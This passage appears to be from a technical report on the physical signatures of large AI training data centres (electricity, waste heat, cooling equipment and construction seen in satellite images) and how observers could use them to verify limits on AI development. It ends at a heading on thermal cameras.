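# Physical and electromagnetic signatures that reveal large AI training facilities

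## How a training facility turns electricity into observable traces

An AI training facility is a data centre, a building or campus full of computers, where thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to produce an AI model. Nearly all the electricity that reaches those chips turns into heat. The largest sites can now draw more power than San Diego uses on average, and they have to shed that energy as fast as they take it in. They therefore leave traces in satellite images, on the power grid, in water use, in public records and, at close range, in sound and radio noise. A measurable physical trace of this kind is usually called a signature. How far away an observer can detect each signature, and how hard it is to weaken, matters to anyone who hopes to verify a limit on AI development.

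### Energy in, heat out

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, whereas an electric motor turns electricity into motion and an aluminium smelter stores some of it in the metal. Current charges and discharges the chip's billions of microscopic switches, and electrical resistance turns the energy into heat. The output, a pattern of ones and zeros, carries away practically none of it. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) concludes from the conservation of energy that most of the electricity used by computing and cooling equipment becomes waste heat. For computing equipment alone, the share is nearly all of it, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) findings summarised in Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI and Heat Pumps* (2025). *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes how the company Qarnot Computing uses this heat by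 installing computers in residential buildings, where they do the job of electric radiators.

An observer can therefore estimate a facility's power use from either the electricity going in or the heat coming out. A builder can choose whether the heat goes into the air, a river or a town's heating pipes, but can reduce the amount only by computing less or buying chips that do more computation per watt. Cooling machinery only moves heat, and adds some of its own. Storing the heat only delays its release, and every day a facility of 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) gives off enough to warm another 50,000 cubic metres of water, about twenty Olympic swimming pools, by 40 °C.

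AI facilities also produce their heat in an unusually small space. A current Nvidia rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that stands on about half a square metre and holds 72 AI chips. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large machines outdoors.

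### From chips to megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications in parallel. Many are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia; Google and Amazon design their own. The chips sit in servers, computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and network connections. IT power is the electricity used by the servers and the network equipment between them. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to this. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures this overhead as total facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the average for data centres of 30 MW and more is 1.44, according to figures collected by the research group Epoch AI in its *Methodology*.

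Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts measure a site's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half of the numbers and that most large training runs don't use. Epoch AI therefore halves the figure and divides a site's total 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ to get its size in H100-equivalents.

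Four factors lead from chips to the power that a whole site needs:

*facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE*

Server power per chip is the whole server's power consumption divided by its number of AI chips. IT overhead covers the switches and management computers outside the servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. The last factor is the ratio at full load, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. It uses 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence from the site suggests a different value.

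An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. According to NVIDIA's specification, a server with eight of them draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. IT overhead raises this to 1.45 kilowatts, and cooling and losses raise it to between 1.7 and 2.0, so well under half of the electricity that enters the site reaches an AI chip.

Newer chips get more computing out of each watt. The first stage of Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, held about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, and the company's securities filing listed their "compute power" as about 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power for 278,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.45 kW for an actual H100.

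The table applies both values at four sizes. Its cost column uses Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) of IT power. The lower figure is for the newer chips.

| H100-equivalents | IT power: H100 / GB200 | Facility power: H100 / GB200 | GB200 racks | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 / 0.9 MW | 1.7–2.0 / 1.0–1.2 MW | 6 | $33–55 million |
| 10,000 | 15 / 8.6 MW | 17–20 / 10–12 MW | 55 | $330–550 million |
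| 100,000 | 145 / 86 MW | 174–203 / 103–120 MW | 550 | $3.3–5.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,450 / 860 MW | 1,740–2,030 / 1,030–1,200 MW | 5,500 | $33–55 billion |

The costs are rough, especially in the top row, because Epoch AI built its cost model for large sites and applies the same cost per watt to every chip. The model holds up reasonably well at 100,000 chips. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that the servers alone for a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost more than $4 billion, and the computing share of Epoch AI's estimate is $3.8 billion.

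Floor space follows a less regular pattern. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how treaty parties could enforce limits on AI hardware, a facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and one of 10,000 needs roughly 2,000 square metres. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* counts about 240,000 square metres and 770,000 GPUs in SpaceXAI's three buildings around Memphis, or about 3,100 square metres per 10,000 GPUs. Sites also include land outside the buildings, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the cloud company Oracle runs for OpenAI, occupies 3.5 square kilometres in total.

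The 5,500 racks needed for a million H100-equivalents would occupy only about 2,750 square metres, less than half a soccer field, and would be fairly easy to hide if the chips did not have to run. Nearly everything else on the site is there to bring electricity in, take heat out, or leave room for people and cables.

### Why published figures disagree

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW. SemiAnalysis estimates more than 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, which is about 50% more power per chip.

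The figures differ mostly because they refer to power at different points along the chain. Ten thousand H100s use 7 MW as bare chips and almost 13 MW as complete servers at full load, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW is an order-of-magnitude figure that is somewhat low for that chip. It happens to fit a facility with GB200s quite well. The 150 MW from SemiAnalysis is close to the IT power in the table. The same article also gives a yearly consumption of 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of 181 MW, which is about the expected total with cooling and losses included.

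Epoch AI finds that the data centres it tracks typically consume an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. SemiAnalysis puts the rate above 80% for AI training and at 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing. These estimates are compatible because large AI sites also serve users and run experiments, but a site that only trains models should be at the upper end.

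This matters much more for estimating what a 100 MW site can do than for establishing whether it exists. A facility running at its full 100 MW could hold anywhere from about 49,000 H100-equivalents (if it uses H100s at a PUE of 1.4) to 97,000 (if it uses GB200s at a PUE of 1.2). Power alone therefore fixes the computing capacity to within a factor of two, and knowing the chip type as well makes the estimate much more precise.

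### The largest sites today

Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Together they have 15.7 GW of IT power and about 20.4 GW of total facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five largest by IT power, and its last column divides power by computing capacity.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
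|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon fills New Carlisle with chips of its own design, which need more electricity for each H100-equivalent, so a ranking by heat output would wrongly place it above Abilene in capability.

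Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its database is the best public survey, but Epoch estimates that it covers only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centres that nobody has catalogued, so it is not necessarily hidden.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time for record computing capacity at seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028 if construction goes to plan. A project that keeps up with the frontier has to add chips, which makes its signatures larger.

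### Noticing a site and knowing what it is

Detection means noticing that something is there. Identification means establishing that it is an AI facility, and attribution means establishing whose it is and what it runs. Evidence that is sufficient for one of these tasks can be useless for the next.

Epoch AI searched Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon was building data centres somewhere in the county. A satellite image showed a large patch of freshly cleared land, which was enough to detect a site, though it could have been for a warehouse. Closer images showed buildings that might be data centres, and comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana confirmed that they were and that Amazon owned them. But Amazon rents computing capacity to others, and the satellite images did not show who the tenants were. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes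 leaves its users unknown. Colossus 2 belongs to one company, but at least two others, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, use it.

AI facilities are hard to identify from electricity records. A large, constant load could come from an AI facility or from a cryptocurrency mine, of which the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 MW (Koopmanschap and Barten).

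### Who searches, and what they can measure

Parties to an agreement limiting AI would need to know whether the others were complying. Some proposed limits are far below the size of today's largest sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Anthony Aguirre would prohibit systems above 10²⁰ operations per second, and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit systems above 10¹⁹. If those are 8-bit operations, the limits correspond to about 50,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents. An undeclared facility, meaning one not reported to the body or government that is supposed to know about it, would therefore break such an agreement at a few per cent of the size of Colossus 2, or less. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls.

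Rival states have a reason to search even without a treaty, since computing capacity is a fair guide to what the other side can build. The situation is very different when a group tries to build an AI hidden from a hostile government or AI in power, because the searcher already controls the territory.

Access mainly determines what a searcher can measure. A state or research group that has satellites and public records but cannot enter the territory is an outside observer. It can watch land clearing, count cooling units and generators, map surface temperatures and read any permits local authorities publish, but it cannot read the electricity meter. Epoch AI works largely as an outside observer, using commercial images, though for some sites it also uses drone footage, which a closed country would not allow.

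An inspector is a treaty body with agreed access to utility data, sensors and suspect sites. This access lets it examine electricity and water records and measure the short-range signatures, but the host has to grant it and handles much of the data first. A state can close its airspace to inspection flights or withhold its utilities' records.

A domestic controller has authority over the meters, the grid and physical access in the place where the project would hide, and it needs nobody's permission to investigate. It can compare the electricity that power stations send out with what customers pay for, trace a discrepancy along a particular line, and send someone to look.

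Which observer matters therefore depends on who is hiding the facility. A government concealing its own project has the cooperation of the domestic controller and can fake or withhold the records an inspector would request. A private group hiding from its government may avoid detection by satellite but still have its electricity use recorded in utility bills.

Construction gives a searcher months of warning before the first chip runs, while the heat and electricity demand begin only when the machines switch on. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching 1 GW of facility power took one to 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July of that year. A project that moves into an existing building gives much less warning. SpaceXAI's first Memphis site filled an empty appliance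 factory with 100,000 H100s in 122 days.

| Signature | Range | Observers who can use it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, company filings, tax agreements | Any distance, where authorities publish them | All three; the inspector and domestic controller can also demand unpublished ones | Before and during construction |
| Cleared land, new buildings | Orbit | All three | Construction |
| Cooling units, substations, generators | Orbit, in high-resolution images | All three | Late construction and operation |
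| Warm roofs, exhaust air and water in thermal infrared | Orbit for large sources; aircraft or drones for small ones | Outside observer from orbit; inspector with flight rights; domestic controller | Operation |
| Water intake and discharge | Utility records; on the spot at the pipe or river | Inspector, domestic controller | Operation |
| Metered electricity use | Utility records | Inspector, domestic controller | Operation |
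| Power fluctuations from chips that compute in step | Other points on the same grid | Domestic controller; inspector with grid sensors | Operation |
| Sound and ground vibration | Near the site | Inspector, domestic controller | Construction and operation |
| Radio emissions and magnetic fields | Close to the equipment or its cables | Inspector, domestic controller | Operation |

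## Buildings, construction and cooling equipment in satellite images

Outside observers can get satellite images of almost any site on Earth. To estimate a facility's power from these images, an analyst finds a candidate site, establishes that it is a data centre, dates its construction, and works out its power from the cooling equipment. Free images are good enough to date early construction, but estimating power requires commercial images sharp enough to count the cooling fans.

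### Resolution, cloud and darkness

Most satellite photographs, which specialists call electro-optical images, record visible and near-infrared sunlight reflected from the ground. Each pixel covers a square patch of ground, and the width of that patch is the image's resolution. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at 10 m resolution, and anyone can download the images. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper ones.

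The table combines what Epoch AI reports about each resolution with findings from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst. The last column shows how many pixels span a 5.5 m wide fan, the size used on a large cooling tower.

| Resolution | What becomes visible | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan |
|---|---|---|
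| 10 m | Cleared land, the outline of a site, new buildings and roofs | About half |
| 50 cm | Data halls, substations, rows of generators, large cooling-tower fans | 11 |
| 30 cm or finer | Small fans on chillers, and how many each unit has | 18 or more |

At 10 m resolution, a site of 100,000 square metres covers 1,000 pixels, which is plenty for following its construction. Koopmanschap and Barten give 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which covers only 20 pixels, enough to notice a new building but little more.

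Clouds and smoke block all of these images. Satellites pass often enough that an observer can usually wait for a clear day, but the Federation of American Scientists considers cloud a significant barrier in rainy regions. A synthetic aperture radar satellite sends out microwave pulses, which pass through cloud, and combines the echoes it collects along its path into one sharp image. It needs no sunlight, so it works equally well at night. Metal structures and the corners between walls and ground return strong echoes, which should make a steel frame or a yard full of transformers stand out.

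Radar images have no colour and are harder to interpret, so analysts often pair them with optical ones. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI methods for satellite data, lists a collection of 282,384 such pairs at 10 m resolution, used to train software to match the two kinds of image. The Federation of American Scientists mentions radar only as a subject for further research on data centres, so the case for using it on them rests on physics and on its record with other targets. Even without radar, cloud gives a builder limited protection, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and then stays where it is. In most climates, a run of cloudy weeks only makes the construction dates less precise.

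### Starting from a lead

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a site with a lead from a company announcement, news story, commercial database or social media post, rather than with a satellite image. It already had the Stargate site in Abilene on an older list of computer clusters, and a *New York Times* article led it to Madison County. If the researchers can't find the site in images of the area, they use AI tools to look for written sources, and often find a permit with a more precise address.

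Searching for one site sometimes reveals others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in satellite images of a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, though anyone would expect data centres there.

### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

Most data centres are big boxes with flat, pale roofs, and so are most warehouses. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features that occur together:

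- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof. It usually consists of rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.
- **Backup generators**, most of them diesel engines in long boxes, stand in a row along the side of the building. Some have visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, where transformers change the voltage of the grid's electricity, stands nearby. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top.

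Cooling units, generators and substations are also found where there is no data centre. Hospitals have generators, factories have substations, and a substation next to a data hall may supply somebody else. However, all three rarely appear around one building in the quantities that an AI facility needs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, generators can be distinguished from cooling units because they have no fans on top, and a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

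These features look different across countries and companies. In the United Arab Emirates and China, substations are often indoors, although in China the cables still come out of the building. Some chillers, the machines that cool the water for the data hall, are also indoors. The hardest case is Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks draw more power. For now, Amazon is one of the world's largest builders of AI facilities, so although fans are the most useful of the three features, an observer can't rule out a site just because its roof looks empty.

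Small facilities are hard to recognise because their cooling equipment is ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment needed at three sizes. At about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. At 1 MW, a facility can use air-cooled chillers, which are also used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, it needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of all US commercial buildings have.

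Identifying a building as a data centre also doesn't establish that it is used for AI. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, builders started clearing three zones at the same time in October 2023. Only two later received enough cooling for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so Epoch AI excludes the third from its count. Cooling is not always a sufficient guide. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed five data centres and a tent-like building from its estimate for Prometheus, based on information that a sharper image would not have supplied. An industry expert who knew the project had told it that the tent was not for AI and that the 129,000 H100s it had placed in the five data centres were somewhere else. The correction lowered the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

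### Dating the construction

Data centre construction follows a fairly regular order. Builders clear the land, mark out the halls, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, close the roof and clad the walls. They then install the cooling and electrical equipment, and finally test and start up the facility, which the industry calls commissioning. The first clearing and the closing of the roof are visible in satellite images at 10 m resolution. For a short period between these two stages, the inside of the building is open to the sky. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could use images of the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

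Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how far in advance construction can reveal a facility. Land clearing in Omaha, Nebraska, began in November 2021, well over two years before the first chips ran. Epoch AI counts the first building as operational from April 2024, six months after its roof was complete, and the second from November 2024, eight months after its roof was complete. Builders started the third building's roof in March 2025, and the building probably opened in June 2026.

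The Federation of American Scientists used the same approach to test a company's statements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers announced the centre in October 2024 as the largest in the region, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said on 15 October that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a road.

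The images support Khazna's next statement less well. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground on the eastern side. That image was taken 18 days before the statement, so it doesn't quite refute it alone. Later images do, unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures", which the study leaves open. The foundations were still changing in May and June, and the steel neared completion only around August, when part of the eastern side was still exposed.

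Khazna's schedule slipped too. The company first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and completion within 15 months, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the end of the "initial project phase", which is much more realistic, according to the study. The roof was not well advanced until November 2025, after the first promised date for operation.

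Epoch AI has similarly checked OpenAI's Stargate announcements. Its *OpenAI Stargate* found foundation work at a site in Saline Township, Michigan, but only some cleared land and no large data centre under construction at Lordstown, Ohio.

Dated satellite images can expose a company that exaggerates its progress, as Khazna did, or a government that understates its progress to hide a project. They work this well when the site's location is already known. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which at the time could have belonged to any building project.

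### Establishing that it runs

Sites change much less after construction. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images are better for tracking construction than operations, and parked cars show little more than that staff are present. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that satellites would probably be good at tracking the construction of undersea sites but much worse at finding finished ones.

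Moving fans are the best optical sign of operation. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour and leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI counts Horinger's first building as running from June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling towers showed these smears. In March 2026, images also showed condensed water vapour above that building's towers, but none above another building on the campus. The other building had its cooling towers but still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it as running until May.

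Coloured smears on a few fans are not enough to show that a data centre is operational, because builders test cooling systems before the servers arrive. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational, and estimates the site's IT power at 133 MW. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports smears on only a small number of fans, with construction equipment still on the site, and leaves its estimate at zero.

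This method can still give dates that are too early. Epoch AI had expected Stargate Abilene to reach 600 MW on 1 April 2026, but moved the date to late May after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was operational on 22 April. Buildings can look finished for weeks before the machines inside are ready. Thermal images may be a better guide because they detect heat from the machines themselves.

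### From fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment has to remove nearly all the heat the chips produce, so its size indicates how much power the chips can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group focuses on cooling because there is often little other information about power.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict how much heat a unit can remove. The inputs are all things that an analyst can see or measure from above: the type of equipment, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The IT power of the site then follows from the number of units:

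*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

Multiplying the estimated IT power by peak PUE gives total facility power. The cooling overhead, which is the ratio of total cooling capacity to IT power, accounts for the heat that cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lights. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

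Epoch AI's worked example is a building on Google's Omaha campus. It has seven cooling towers visible from above, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

A permit document allows a check, because it states how much water the towers can handle, 144,480 US gallons a minute. Engineers rate cooling towers in "tons", a unit left over from the ice trade. By convention, each ton corresponds to three gallons a minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat:

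*144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons*

*48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW*

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The second uses a convention that in effect assumes the water cools by 5.6 °C in the tower. If it actually cooled by half as much, the same flow would carry half the heat. The permit therefore confirms the size of the equipment very well but doesn't show how hard Google runs it.

Omaha also shows that IT power can be far below cooling capacity. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually assumes for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling would correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building on the campus, so an estimate based only on the image would be more than twice the listed figure. Epoch AI's page on the site does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare cooling, or the building may also hold non-AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves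 out of its computing estimates.

### How wrong the estimate can be

Product specifications imply that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, because the heat it removes depends on how the operator runs it, including details such as fan speed that satellite images don't show. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value.

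Those percentages probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Many of the reference values are estimates, such as a figure for IT power based on a reported number of chips. Epoch AI also adjusted the model using the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. A model normally does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so Epoch AI's wider margin, the factor of 1.4, is safer for a site that nobody has studied before.

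Misidentifying cooling equipment causes much larger errors than miscounting it. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave a result of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the machines were actually air-cooled condensers. Both kinds of equipment look like boxes with fans on top from above. But a cooling tower removes a great deal of heat by evaporating some of its water, while an air-cooled condenser only blows air past closed pipes and needs many more fans to remove the same amount of heat. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the result was so implausible. A similar mistake that produced a plausible number would be much harder to catch.

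Colossus, SpaceXAI's first site in Memphis, uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates of its capacity range from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Estimates this imprecise would still be enough to tell whether a site is at ten times a power limit.

The substations narrow the estimate of the site's power capacity. The city's utility had marked two of them on a satellite image, one with 8 MW and one with a planned 150 MW. A third, visible in a later image, is about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's plans confirmed this, bringing the total to about 308 MW. The inference worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar, neighboring substation.

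Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence where it can. For Stargate Abilene, it has six sources on power, including cooling equipment, chip counts and direct reports. These give estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An outside observer studying a facility in a closed country would have fewer sources and a wider range of estimates.

Cooling also limits how much computing a site can sustain, so it can help expose inflated claims about capacity. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Chips that need 1 GW can't run for long with a third of the cooling they require. The site has since grown past 1 GW.

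### From megawatts to chips

AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power they use. The federation concedes that satellite images can't show chips, but replies that the images still offer an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and a broad estimate of capacity.

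Later work has mostly answered the objection as it applies to power. Epoch AI's cooling model gives usable estimates of power capacity, though not of consumption at a given moment, as long as the analyst identifies the equipment correctly.

Heim and Pilz are still right that satellite images don't reveal which chips a building contains. At the Omaha campus, Epoch AI lists the same 79 MW of IT power for each building. The first holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, while the third adds about 111,000 because Google filled it with newer chips. Epoch AI projects that the fifth, due in 2028, will add about 400,000, which would be ten times the first building's computing capacity for the same power.

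Epoch AI fills this gap with market data. It estimates which chips each company has bought and assumes they go into service about three months later. A Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, would contain Nvidia's B200. This method works for companies that buy openly but would be much less reliable for a government that had stockpiled or smuggled its chips.

Estimates keep changing even for open projects. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its figures for Horinger from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, in one of several hundred entries in its *AI data centers updates*. The new figures imply 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. An observer who estimated Horinger's computing capacity from its cooling equipment and assumed it used the latest Nvidia chips would therefore credit Huawei with about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

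An overestimate of that size matters for judging a rival's strength, but it matters less for a treaty that requires parties to declare every large site, because an undeclared 170 MW data centre is a violation whichever chips it contains.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of tracking data centres, which they doubt can be detected with high reliability. A project could divide its chips among existing data centres, of which about 500 worldwide exceed 10 MW. New chips also deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as those of the year before. At that rate, a 10 MW building filled with new chips in five years could do about ten times as much computing as one today, with the same cooling equipment on the roof. But tracking from the factory would miss chips that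 buyers already own, and somebody would still have to find those.

### Searching without a lead

An undeclared facility may have no announcement, news story or public permit, so the search has to start from the images. The first obstacle is the size of the area to be searched. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. States with their own satellites don't pay by the square kilometre, but they still have to examine all the images.

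It would be cheaper to look for change in free images first and buy sharp ones only where something has happened. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, provides some evidence that the first stage works. He used a standard index of greenness that compares how strongly the ground reflects near-infrared and red light, since living plants reflect much of the first and absorb the second:

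*NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)*

The index runs from −1 to 1. In Sentinel-2 data, nineteen data centre sites showed a detectable break when construction began. At fourteen of them the index fell by at least 0.15, with a median fall of 0.35. The loss stayed within each site's footprint.

Janosov already knew where these sites were. Using change detection to find unknown sites would produce a very long list of places, most of them not AI training facilities, because a housing estate or a warehouse causes the same break. It may also miss sites in deserts, where there is little greenness to lose.

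Local planners have a similar problem when they look for unapproved buildings. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compares images from two dates and combines the results with information on planning status. A treaty body could similarly compare new construction with a list of declared sites. It could start from good existing maps, since other researchers have already published the outlines of buildings they detected across whole continents.

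The second stage is to pick out the data centres among the new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings are too generic, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Software would need many labelled examples to learn from. *Space AI* lists collections with 11 million buildings at 30 to 50 cm resolution and more than a million objects at 30 cm, but large data centres are rare, so there are few examples of them.

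In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. This result is the main empirical support for their conclusion that satellites reliably detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

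Four facilities are too few to support a firm conclusion about small sites. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in sixteen tries. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large facilities were in the sample. At the 95% confidence level, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14% if there were 20, or up to 3% if there were 100. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which would determine how useful it is across a whole country. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Smaller sites may be detectable with more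 effort, and intelligence agencies may already do better.

Epoch AI, a small research group, has used public sources and purchased images to locate roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity, most of it within a year. Its first map, in November 2025, had 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's capacity. The map had grown to 86 sites and 44% by September 2026, and it reached the current 46% by early December. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the capacity on its map with an estimate of all the AI chips sold.

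The sites on the map are there mostly because somebody announced, reported or discussed them, which a secret project would try to prevent. The 46% is therefore not the chance of finding a hidden site. The remaining 54% is missing partly because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded beyond the United States. Epoch AI also acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database.

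A blind test would directly measure the chance of finding an unannounced site from orbit. Analysts would search a region without leads, and someone with a complete list of its data centres would count the sites they found and their false alarms. Until someone publishes such a test, the case that satellites can find these sites rests on Clymer's small sample and the fact that large cooling plants are conspicuous. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly expect satellite and aerial images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

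## Waste heat and cooling water

A photograph of a cooling fan shows how much heat a facility could remove. To find out whether the machines inside are running, an observer can try to measure the heat as it leaves. The water loop carries heat from the chips outdoors, where a dry cooler blows air past finned pipes or a cooling tower lets some water evaporate. If the loop has to be colder than either can make it, a chiller first uses a compressor, as a refrigerator does, to move the heat into a warmer circuit. The heat leaves as warm air, water vapour or warm water.

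A thermal camera overhead detects only the outermost surfaces along this route, mainly roofs, fan housings and pipes.

### What a thermal camera measures

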